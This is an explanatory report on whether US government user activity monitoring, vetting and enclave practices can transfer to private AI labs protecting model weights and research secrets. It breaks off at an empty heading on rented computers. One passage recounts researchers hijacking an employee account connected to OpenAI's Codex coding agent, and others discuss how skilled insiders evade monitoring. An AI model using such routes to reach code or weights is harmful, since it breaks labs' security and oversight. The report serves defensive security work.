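# Which classified-network user activity monitoring practices can transfer to private AI labs

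## What classified-network monitoring requires and what AI labs need to protect

User activity monitoring (UAM) records and observes what an identified person does on a computer, to detect insider threats and support investigations. US government agencies must carry it out on their classified networks, and the records include keystrokes and screen captures. An insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, whether knowingly, like a spy on the payroll, or unknowingly, like an employee tricked into giving away a password.

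Companies that develop the most capable AI models have a similar problem. A few files hold the results of their most expensive work, and a rival or a foreign intelligence service might bribe or threaten an employee with access to get a copy. The government's monitoring rules apply to federal agencies and the contractors that handle classified information for them, so a private lab does not have to follow them on its own commercial systems. It can still adopt the practices if it has what those practices depend on.

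### From the 2011 order to the 2014 directive

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. It covers every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network, and all users of those networks, including contractors. Each agency head had to name a senior official to oversee the sharing and safeguarding of classified information, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, report each year on the agency's compliance, and give outside assessors the access they needed.

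The order gave an interagency task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, now called the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), a year to write minimum standards for the programmes. It directed the Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency to develop technical safeguards with the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets standards for networks and devices that hold national security information. The order's text, which appears in the NITTF's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, also forbids these bodies to target disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

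Obama sent agencies the task force's standards on 21 November 2012, in the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). In his covering memorandum, he named the threats as espionage, violent acts against the government or the nation, and unauthorised disclosure of classified information. Agencies had 180 days to establish a programme. The standards contain 26 requirements, which the NITTF's one-page chart, *Insider Threat Minimum Standards*, sorts into six groups: seven on the senior official's duties, five on training the programme's own staff, four on access to information, four on monitoring, three on analysis and response, and three on making the workforce aware of the threat. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, refers to "six minimum standards", it means these groups.

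Only four of the 26 requirements concern monitoring as such:

- The agency must have the technical capability to monitor user activity on all its classified networks. The chart shows monitoring on at least one network as an earlier stage.
- It must have policies for protecting, interpreting and storing what it collects, and for limiting who may see it.
- Every cleared employee (someone whom the government has approved for access to classified information) must sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring and its possible use against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.
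- Banners on both classified and unclassified networks must tell users that monitoring is under way.

The other 22 requirements cover the people, records, training and legal review that make the recordings usable. A company that only bought monitoring software would have a small part of what an agency has.

The CNSS issued its technical rules as Directive 504 (CNSSD 504) on 4 February 2014. That same month, the White House ordered further corrective measures for classified networks, partly to reduce the risk from privileged users, who are administrators with more access than ordinary users. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), a catalogue from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that matches the insider threat rules to particular security controls, lists both documents among its foundations.

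CNSSD 504 is not public. The NITTF marks it "For Official Use Only" on its policy page and invites people with an official need to request it. A later version, which the NITTF dates to 15 September 2016, adds an annex on controls for privileged users and carries the same restriction. Outsiders know about the directive mostly from the task force's explanations of it.

The FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), a part of ODNI, lead the NITTF today, according to the NCSC's *Insider Threat* page. The task force writes guidance, trains staff, advises agencies on tools and assesses their programmes against the 26 requirements. The NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) draws on its assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies, which makes it the best public account of how the rules work in practice.

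Government agencies have not always complied with the monitoring rules. In 2023 the GAO found that the Department of Energy, whose programme dated from 2014, had not put seven required measures in place, even after independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. Defense One (2023) reported that monitoring on all classified networks was among the continuing concerns. An earlier GAO review of six Department of Defense components found that only three had established a baseline of normal activity for detecting anomalies. These organisations have legal authority, dedicated budgets and a decade of outside help, so a lab should expect the work to be slow. That help may also shrink. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) described a plan under which the NCSC would lose staff or close, though the NITTF has since listed training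 dates for 2026.

### What UAM must be able to do

CNSSD 504 defines UAM as the technical capability to observe and record what an individual does "at any time, on any device" that accesses US government information, in order to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations. Annex B of the directive sets five minimum capabilities. The NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a one-page technical bulletin, and the 2024 guide both list five, but they agree on four and differ on the last.

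| Capability | Meaning | NITTF bulletin, 2017 | NITTF guide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke monitoring | Recording the keys a person presses | Listed | Listed |
| Full application content | Keeping the substance of emails, chats, and data imports and exports | Listed | Listed |
| Screen capture | Saving images of what the person's screen displays | Listed | Listed |
| File shadowing | Tracking a document after its name or location has changed | Listed | Listed |
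| Attribution | Tying the collected data to one specific user | Listed | Not listed |
| Triggers | Setting rules that raise an alert when activity meets their conditions | Not listed | Listed |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Immediately after its list, the bulletin calls for agencies to feed UAM data into an analysis system that can identify anomalous behaviour, which is what triggers do. The 2012 policy had already described monitoring as the use of hardware or software "with triggers" on classified networks. A programme that investigates named employees also has to know whose data it holds, whether or not attribution appears on a list. Because the directive is restricted, nobody outside government can check which version follows Annex B more closely.

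The sensible course for a lab is to count six. Recordings that nobody can tie to a person are of little use in an investigation, since any of a dozen people could have been using a shared administrator account. Without triggers, somebody would need to watch the recordings. The NITTF similarly describes UAM as something analysts do, and warns agencies against thinking of it as software to install.

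Agencies can meet these requirements with one product or several. Most use one comprehensive commercial tool, but the NITTF also accepts a combination of security tools if the programme can bring the data together, run triggers across it and detect anomalies with the fidelity that CNSSD 504 requires. This is encouraging for companies, which can buy much of the same software.

The documents differ in which systems they cover. The 2012 minimum standards require monitoring on classified networks, and the 2024 guide applies this to every endpoint (a device at which a person works, such as a laptop or workstation) that holds or accesses national security information, including computers with no network connection. The NITTF interprets CNSSD 504 as requiring UAM on all national security systems, including unclassified ones with information related to weapons systems or military operations.

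The rules therefore already extend beyond strictly classified information. The NITTF adds that agencies can apply the same principles to sensitive unclassified environments, and it cites a federal catalogue of security controls that recommends insider threat practices for controlled unclassified information, which is government data that is not classified but still needs protection. Classification creates the legal duty to monitor, but most of the recording would work just as well on a machine that has never held a classified document. This is the main reason to think that any of it could transfer to a private company.

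### What monitoring adds to ordinary logs

Almost every large organisation already logs what happens on its computers. In government, enterprise audit means logging and reviewing system events that an agency can attribute to users. A CNSS instruction lists these events, which include logons and logoffs, the creation, opening, changing and deletion of files, printing, copying to external drives, changes of privilege, and the import or export of information. Enterprise audit is different from user activity monitoring (UAM).

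Suppose a researcher opens an internal design document, copies two paragraphs and pastes them into a chat with a friend at another company. The audit log would show when the researcher logged on and opened the document. The chat application's log might show a message a minute later, and a well-configured system might also record that some data left the network. An investigator who compared these entries could grow suspicious, but the same entries would appear if the researcher had read the document and then written to the friend about dinner.

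With UAM, the investigator could read the message, because application capture would record its text. Screen images could show the document and the chat window open together, and the keystroke record could include the copy and paste commands and anything typed around them. If the researcher had first saved the document under a harmless name in another folder, file shadowing would still connect the copy to the original.

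The NITTF calls it a common misconception that UAM and audit are the same. It says thorough analysis of audit data can reproduce many facets of UAM but is not an adequate substitute, because audit doesn't typically collect keystrokes, screenshots, file content or shadowing. Whether a lab with good logs needs UAM depends on how often it would need to know the content of an action as well as the fact that it happened. The drawback is that UAM also keeps personal messages, such as one about dinner, even when nothing has leaked.

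### Model weights and the people who can reach them

An agency monitors its networks to protect documents, whereas an AI lab most needs to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer produces weights by training the model on enormous amounts of data, and anyone with a copy has the model for most purposes. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, studied how to prevent the theft of weights and explained that they deserve special attention because they hold the results of everything that went into training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, its structure before training, but might be able to infer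 it from the weights.

A thief who copies a model can also ignore the restrictions and monitoring that the developer places on its own service, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

A person can read or retype a classified document but not a leading model's weights, which ran to terabytes in 2024. Keystroke and screen recording would therefore rarely show the weights, but they could show someone preparing to steal them, for example by running a command that copies a directory, pasting an access key into a chat, or searching for which servers hold the files. RAND expects the size of the weights to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A lab's other secrets are more like a government agency's. Many more people need to know a model's architecture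 than need its weights, and monitoring software can't record how much of it an engineer has memorised.

RAND interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to attack a lab to get at its model weights. In several of these, an attacker bribes or extorts an employee, or sends someone to apply for a job at the lab in order to steal. The experts disagreed about many things, especially what the most capable states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that labs should put significant effort into reducing it. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders, because an intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop or account appears on the system as that employee.

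How much protection a lab needs depends on whom it hopes to keep out. RAND expresses this in five security levels:

- **SL1:** the system can probably stop amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** it can probably stop most professional attackers who are opportunistic or make only a moderate effort.
- **SL3:** it can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** it can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
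- **SL5:** it could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, a level that RAND judged unachievable in 2024.

RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them and is the first level where RAND recommends an insider threat programme, so the argument for UAM at a lab begins there. Monitoring becomes harder above SL3, since an employee working for a foreign intelligence service has that service's training and equipment, and may know what the software flags.

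A lab at that point cannot adopt the government's whole programme, and does not need to. Some parts depend on things any employer has. Installing recording software on a laptop, for instance, requires administrative control of the machine, which a company has for the laptops it owns. Other parts depend on the state. The minimum standards give an agency's insider threat staff access to polygraph reports and foreign contact reports, which come from a personnel security system that a private lab does not run. Whether a practice can transfer therefore depends on what it requires and whether the lab has it.

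## Identifying what depends on security clearances

Users of classified networks need a security clearance, so the government has already investigated the people it monitors. An AI lab that copied only the monitoring software would know much less about its users, and it would have weaker penalties to deter them.

### What a clearance adds to monitoring

An applicant for a clearance completes the SF-86, a government questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record. Knowingly lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then judge the results against published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble.

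After the clearance decision, agencies run automated checks of a cleared person's records between investigations, a practice called continuous vetting. Cleared people must also report their foreign travel and any close, continuing contacts with foreign nationals under SEAD 3, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence. Some posts have further requirements. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule for private companies that handle classified information, agencies whose policies allow polygraphs may require one, and an agency can also require a contractor's employee to complete a financial disclosure form.

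This information helps analysts interpret what the monitoring software records. Suppose an engineer searches for files at two in the morning in a part of the network unrelated to their project. They could be curious, or working to a deadline. But if they had also recently taken an unreported trip abroad and paid off a large debt with money from an unknown source, an analyst would have good reason to look more closely. An agency might know all three facts, whereas a lab might know only about the search.

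Agencies can combine these records because the law lets them. The NITTF cites an amended executive order that also lets an agency use the reports it receives from the vetting process for its insider threat programme.

The threat of losing a clearance also deters misconduct. When the government revokes a clearance, any contractor that employs the person must immediately end their access to classified information. Other cleared employers depend on the same government decision, so the loss can end a career in the field. A lab can dismiss an engineer it no longer trusts, but a competitor that knows nothing about the case can hire the engineer soon afterward.

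### Records that only the government holds

Some of the information behind these decisions comes from sources a company could also use, such as court records and former colleagues, and some is available only to the state. An agency needs legal authority for each source, so an insider threat office does not automatically see everything in the table below.

| Subject | What an agency may be able to use | What a private lab can use |
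|---|---|---|
| Foreign travel | Border-crossing records, to compare with the trips a person reported | The employee's own account, company travel bookings and the locations of logins |
| Money | Reports that banks file with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, about suspicious activity and large cash transactions | A credit report, with the person's permission, and public records such as bankruptcies |
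| Criminal history | The FBI's national databases | Court records, usually through a background-check company |
| Links to foreign intelligence | Secret reporting on adversaries and the people they recruit | Sanctions lists, open research and any warnings the government decides to share |

A lab could fill some of these gaps by asking its employees for the information. Most would probably declare their foreign trips honestly, but someone hiding a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer would also hide the trip. Employees could not tell the lab about suspicious activity reports, because the law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed one.

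Intelligence on adversaries is the hardest to replace. An intelligence agency might learn from an intercepted message or a defector that a rival service has recruited someone at a particular lab. The recruit could have a real degree, excellent references and no debts, and an ordinary background check would then find nothing wrong.

The government could choose to help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days (by early October 2026) to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include threat intelligence and help with personnel vetting. The agencies don't have to offer either, and the memorandum gives no company a legal right to a record or a vetting decision.

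### What cleared contractors already do

Cleared contractors, which are private companies that the government has approved to handle classified information, have run insider threat programmes under government rules for a decade. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects many of these companies, traces the requirement for such programmes to the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. The requirement took effect on 18 May 2016, and the agency began checking compliance that December.

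The current rule, 32 CFR Part 117, requires contractors to do much of what agencies must do. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, a contractor must gather, combine and report information that points to a potential or actual insider threat. It must appoint a senior official to run the programme, who must hold a clearance and is normally a US citizen. The company must inspect its own programme at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so and has corrected any problems. Government inspectors also conduct their own reviews, sometimes without notice.

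Contractors must also report what they learn about cleared employees. The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* cover adverse information and suspicious contacts, such as an approach that suggests a foreign service may be targeting someone, but exclude rumour and innuendo. The company must track security violations to spot a pattern of carelessness or a possible insider threat, and must apply a graduated scale of discipline. Courts have held that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports the government requires.

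The rule sets only general requirements for monitoring itself. It calls for policies on monitoring user activity ("either automated or manual"), protecting the logs, limiting who may see them, and informing users through banners and agreements. Unlike CNSSD 504, which applies to agencies, it does not list keystrokes or screen captures, and it leaves technical detail to guidance from the government body that oversees the contractor.

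These monitoring provisions apply to systems that a contractor uses to create, store, process or distribute classified information, and the government must authorise each system before the contractor puts classified information on it. The provisions do not cover sensitive but unclassified government information, though a contract may impose other duties. A defence company can therefore monitor its classified systems intensively and keep only ordinary logs on its other systems. If an AI lab won a classified contract, the provisions would cover the systems used for that contract but not the model weights on its commercial network.

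In return, the eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program* makes the overseeing agencies responsible for giving contractors access to relevant data, a designated way to report threats, and advice on training. Most importantly, the government does the vetting and decides who is eligible for a clearance.

A contractor sees little of the evidence behind the government's clearance decision. Its security staff may read an employee's SF-86 only to check that it is complete, and they may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. A contractor's analysts therefore cannot use the SF-86 to interpret an alert, as an agency's analysts can with vetting reports. The contractor mainly receives the decision itself and later notice of any suspension or revocation.

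The contractors' experience is encouraging for a lab because it shows that private firms can appoint a responsible official, train staff, monitor sensitive systems and inspect their own programmes. Their experience is weak evidence that a company can replace the government's vetting, because the contractors have never had to do so.

A lab also cannot apply to join the clearance system on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the lab must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Once approved, it may request clearances only for the minimum number of people its classified work requires, and the rule forbids building up "a cache of cleared employees". A lab therefore could not use a small defence contract to clear everyone who handles its commercial weights.

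Citizenship is a further obstacle. The government can give a non-citizen limited access only in rare cases, when a contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. That access excludes top secret and intelligence information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a mid-2026 article, cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are now citizens, but a lab that required clearances would still lose many of its best people.

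According to the federal government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, national security vetting covers any job in which a person could significantly affect the country's security, even if the job involves no classified information. Someone who can copy a leading model's weights arguably holds such a job. But the lab lacks a legal route into the vetting system. The government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, and a lab's commercial weights normally meet none of these conditions.

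### What the law lets a private employer check

A lab therefore has to vet people itself, as an ordinary employer. Federal law allows a fairly thorough background check, forbids most polygraphs, and limits how much an employer may consider where someone comes from.

**Background checks.** The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer gets a report from a background-check company. The employer must first tell the person, in a separate document, that it may get a report, and must get their written permission. Before refusing them a job or making another adverse employment decision because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The act also stops these companies from reporting some older information, such as arrests from more than seven years ago, except for jobs paying $75,000 or more, which would include most technical jobs at a lab.

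These steps are manageable when the issue is a criminal record or a false degree. They are a bigger problem when the employer suspects espionage, because the person learns what the employer knows. The act lets the head of a federal agency waive the advance notice for certain national security investigations, but it gives private employers no equivalent power.

State law can add to the difficulty. Most leading labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses an outside investigator's report must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the person request a copy. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate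 should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A lab could avoid some of these duties by using its own investigators, but it would need to hire and train them.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test. It exempts public employers and allows the federal government to test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors. Labs have no general exemption, so they cannot use polygraphs to screen people for access to model weights.

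An employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that employee and explain its grounds in writing beforehand. It cannot dismiss someone based on the result alone. Losing the polygraph may matter less than losing access to the government's records, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow.

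Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate because of national origin. 8 U.S.C. 1324b forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when hiring or firing. It protects citizens, many permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. It generally does not protect people on temporary work visas, but Title VII still does. A lab that barred everyone born in China from its model weights would be taking a serious legal risk. The rule would also be poor security, because foreign intelligence services can recruit people born in America too.

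Both laws make exceptions for government requirements. Title VII allows an employer to turn away someone who has not met a security requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order. The citizenship law allows restrictions that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A cleared contractor can rely on these exceptions when it reserves a classified job for citizens, but a lab that invents its own clearance levels cannot, because no government rule requires them.

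The government can suddenly require a lab to exclude employees by nationality, which the lab could hardly do on its own initiative. On 12 June 2026, according to Just Security, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

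Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead. The test comes from an arms-export rule that has companies look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and continuing business or financial ties. The depth of the check would depend on the job. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would need a review of their contacts, and those who could move raw weights would need the most thorough scrutiny. A lab using this approach should ask everyone in the same job the same questions, regardless of citizenship.

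The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical questions, so a lab could not simply copy the mental health parts of the SF-86. The act also limits what employers, including cleared companies, can do about a worrying employee. When the 2016 requirements arrived, the National Law Review warned contractors that acting on a fear of violence could break the law unless the employee posed a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm.

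### The five tiers in the SL5 draft

The most developed attempt at a private clearance system comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs, government specialists and data centre companies on protection against the most capable states. The preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) assigns every position at a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the model weights.

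| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with deeper and more frequent checks as tiers rise | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and acknowledgement of monitoring |
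| SenL-3 | As above, at greater depth | More intensive | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and their references | More intensive again | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges that some actions need two people's approval |
| SenL-5 | Verified interviews, with screening repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

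The draft leaves the exact definitions, the criteria for judging a case and the alert thresholds to a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the task force dates to November 2025. The table therefore outlines the system but lacks the detail needed to run it.

The disclosure form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86", imitates the government's questionnaire but relies on sources that a company can lawfully use. It could prompt honest people to disclose problems, such as a debt or a relative in a foreign government, before they get access. Someone who lied on it would risk dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas lying on the government form can lead to prosecution. Repeating the checks every 13 to 18 months partly makes up for the lack of continuous government data, although a person's circumstances can change a lot in a year.

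An employer can ask for notice of travel as a condition of access, but restrictions after employment are harder to impose in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. A former custodian could still owe the lab confidentiality, but the lab could not usually stop them from joining a rival. Thiergart and colleagues list two unresolved legal questions: how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

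### Can private vetting be enough?

Thiergart and colleagues describe the tiers as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, then ask whether even this is sufficient for SL5. The case for involving the government starts with the adversary the draft assumes, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A state with those resources can carefully prepare an agent's background, or wait until a well-vetted employee has a sick child or a gambling debt and can be pressured. Governments hold the records most likely to expose either plan, and the powers to investigate further.

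The main argument for private vetting is that labs can start now. Government help requires a willing government and possibly new legislation, neither of which a lab controls. Private vetting can also include the foreign researchers whom the clearance system mostly excludes. A clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty, since Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both held one when they copied classified files.

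Other controls can also support private vetting. The draft requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights, partly out of doubt that private checks can stop a sophisticated adversary. At least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. An agent who passed the vetting would still need to deceive or recruit a colleague, although a state that can place one agent might manage to place two.

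The SL5 Task Force (2026) has since described the choice more explicitly, setting out two paths in a web edition updated on 4 June. Its *Personnel Screening* page says that a formal government partnership, using existing powers to investigate and judge applicants, would provide "the strongest assurance". The alternative is the tier system, which labs can use without the government, though government information would greatly improve it. The *Open Questions* page still lists as undecided whether private vetting is sufficient.

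Whether private vetting is enough probably depends on the job and the attacker. Private checks are a reasonable defence against someone with a history of theft, a false identity or an undisclosed business interest, and most people at a lab cannot access the weights. For the few who can, private vetting looks inadequate against a state's strongest effort. Two-person approval reduces the damage one bad decision can do, but it does not help the lab identify anyone working for a foreign intelligence service.

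As a compromise, Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send a lab only a recommendation about access, similar to the arrangement contractors already have. This would protect intelligence sources and avoid some of the conflict with California's disclosure rules. Congress could also override those rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs. However, the lab would be acting on a warning that it could neither examine nor explain to the employee. People who lose a government clearance can generally ask for the reasons and seek a review, so a lab that accepted such recommendations would need to arrange something similar with the government.

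## Choosing which systems and people to monitor

A classified network has a clear boundary. The agency approves the machines that connect to it and keeps them in secured rooms, and staff usually have a separate computer for unclassified work. The NITTF uses "enclave" to mean a group of systems that operate under the same security rules inside one continuous perimeter. UAM must run on every endpoint that holds or accesses national security information, so once an agency has drawn the perimeter, it can list exactly which machines to monitor.

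An AI lab that applied the same rule to its own secrets would struggle to write the list. In one morning, an engineer might edit code on a company laptop at home, discuss it in a chat app on a personal phone, and start a training run on rented computers in another state.

### Where a lab keeps its secrets

Model weights are the easier case, because they are large files and the lab can decide where to put them. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some labs still stored weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected them to move the files into data centres. RAND recommends gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as early as SL2, because many other protections depend on it. A lab that monitors its main storage carefully can still lose a model through a copy left on a test server.

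Research secrets are much harder to gather in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages, developers' hard drives and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It is also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

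OpenAI shows how widely such knowledge can spread inside a company. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone who could access its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo). The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

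OpenAI replied that the monorepo does not contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and both the company and one of the five sources told Reuters that it has restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts are compatible, since the sources described most of the code and OpenAI described the exceptions, but they would lead to different monitoring plans. The lab would need to monitor every engineer's laptop if the monorepo holds important secrets, but only the people with access to the separate repositories if those secrets are kept elsewhere. Neither account gives the number of people who can read each repository, so an outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth.

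*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub's access permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company cannot use them to let someone read one directory of a monorepo but not another. The company can require a colleague to review a change before it takes effect, but this does not limit what people can read.

Plumb also describes an attack that recording software on laptops would probably have missed. In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI's public community forum and used a flaw in the company's login system to take over an employee's account without touching the employee's laptop. The account was connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had access to the monorepo. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped, less than 72 hours after finding the first bug. A lab's boundary therefore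 has to include accounts and coding agents as well as machines. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, recommends giving each agent its own identity, which would also help investigators distinguish an agent's actions from the employee's.

Personal devices and remote work add further gaps. A lab does not administer an employee's own phone, so it normally cannot install monitoring there. The simplest solution is to let only company-managed machines log in to sensitive systems, including any chat channels where people discuss secrets. UAM also works on managed laptops used remotely, but it cannot detect someone photographing the screen at home.

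### Three ways to draw the boundary

Most of the agency programmes the NITTF has worked with found it useful to map their networks and endpoints before installing anything. A lab could start its map with every copy of the weights, then add the accounts that can read them and the machines those accounts log in from.

A lab could monitor everyone on every system. This would cover research secrets however widely they had spread, and would leave no unmonitored accounts for an attacker to take over. Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* argues that government should monitor unclassified networks too, because the same people use both kinds of network and spend most of their time on the unclassified one, where signs of trouble may appear first. The author works for Forcepoint, which sells monitoring software, but the point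 about where signs may appear is sound, since an engineer planning to steal weights would probably contact the buyer from an ordinary laptop or phone.

The drawback of monitoring all of a lab's systems is that the lab would record the activity of thousands of people who could not steal the weights, including their passwords and private messages, and those records would be worth stealing. Monitoring this broadly would also go further than the government's minimum standards, which require monitoring only on classified networks.

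Under role-based monitoring, a lab records people more closely if they could do more damage, as in the five personnel tiers that Thiergart and colleagues propose. A lab can start with its existing systems, without building a new network. It should choose whom to monitor by their actual permissions, because a job title may not show that someone can read the whole monorepo. It should also include administrators, who may be able to give themselves access to almost anything. The NITTF recommends additional monitoring for these privileged users and advises against telling the IT staff who install the monitoring software how its detection rules work.

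The remaining option is to build an enclave and monitor everything inside it. This is closest to what agencies do on classified networks. The boundary is easy to explain to employees, who know the lab records all their work in the enclave and can keep personal messages out of it. But an enclave takes longer to build, and the recordings would not include anything that happened outside it, such as the engineer's messages to a buyer.

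The enclave is the best fit for protecting weights, because a lab can put nearly all the relevant activity inside it. Role-based monitoring is better suited to research secrets and to the ordinary laptops of people who also work in the enclave. A lab can combine the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect that a company might reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its research knowledge.

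### The SL5 draft's network and weight enclaves

The SL5 draft proposes the nearest private equivalent of a classified network. The task force hopes labs will be able to start operating the design by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues describe two boundaries, one inside the other.

The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, where a lab would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models. The network is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. It can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart noted in her talk that the city office matters because engineers do not want to move to a data centre in the desert.

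Every machine on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to the standards for rooms that hold highly classified information. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden there. Employees would do their other work in Black Zones, which have no network path to the protected information. Nobody could connect to the SL5 Network from an ordinary home, so it would mostly avoid the problems of personal devices and remote work.

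The inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of the SL5 Network for systems that need direct access to the weights. These systems train, fine-tune or run models, or study their internal workings. Each enclave must be in one building. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

This last rule changes what a lab needs to monitor. If nobody types commands inside an enclave, keystroke recording there will capture very little. The important human actions happen at its edge, where people write, approve and sign the code that goes in and receive the results that come out. A lab would want to record activity most fully on the machines where they do this.

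A hardware limit on outgoing data helps protect model weights even if monitoring fails. For example, if the limit were 100 kilobytes per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 231 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limit also does not protect research secrets, since a few lines of code would pass through in a fraction of a second. Protecting those secrets depends on the outer boundary and the people inside it.

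### Reducing the number of people with access

Reducing the number of people with access to the weights leaves the lab fewer people to vet closely and record. RAND calls this reduction a critical part of protecting against insiders at SL3, but its experts disagreed about how far to go. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number aggressively, for example to the "low tens", while others considered that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

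Much of the disagreement is about lost productivity, and a lab can reduce that loss by changing the kind of access people have. Researchers testing a model's behaviour need its answers, and those studying its internal workings may need measurements from particular layers, but neither group necessarily needs to copy the model's weight files. RAND recommends software interfaces that let people do such work while making the weights harder to copy. The lab can then record each request at the interface, which is a much narrower task than interpreting everything a researcher does on a laptop.

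Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same principle to research secrets through compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information their work requires. This reduces the number of endpoints that hold a secret and the number of people who know all of it. The drawbacks are greater than for weights, because researchers often make progress by reading each other's work. A lab might start by moving its few most valuable projects out of the monorepo.

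### Monitoring rented computers

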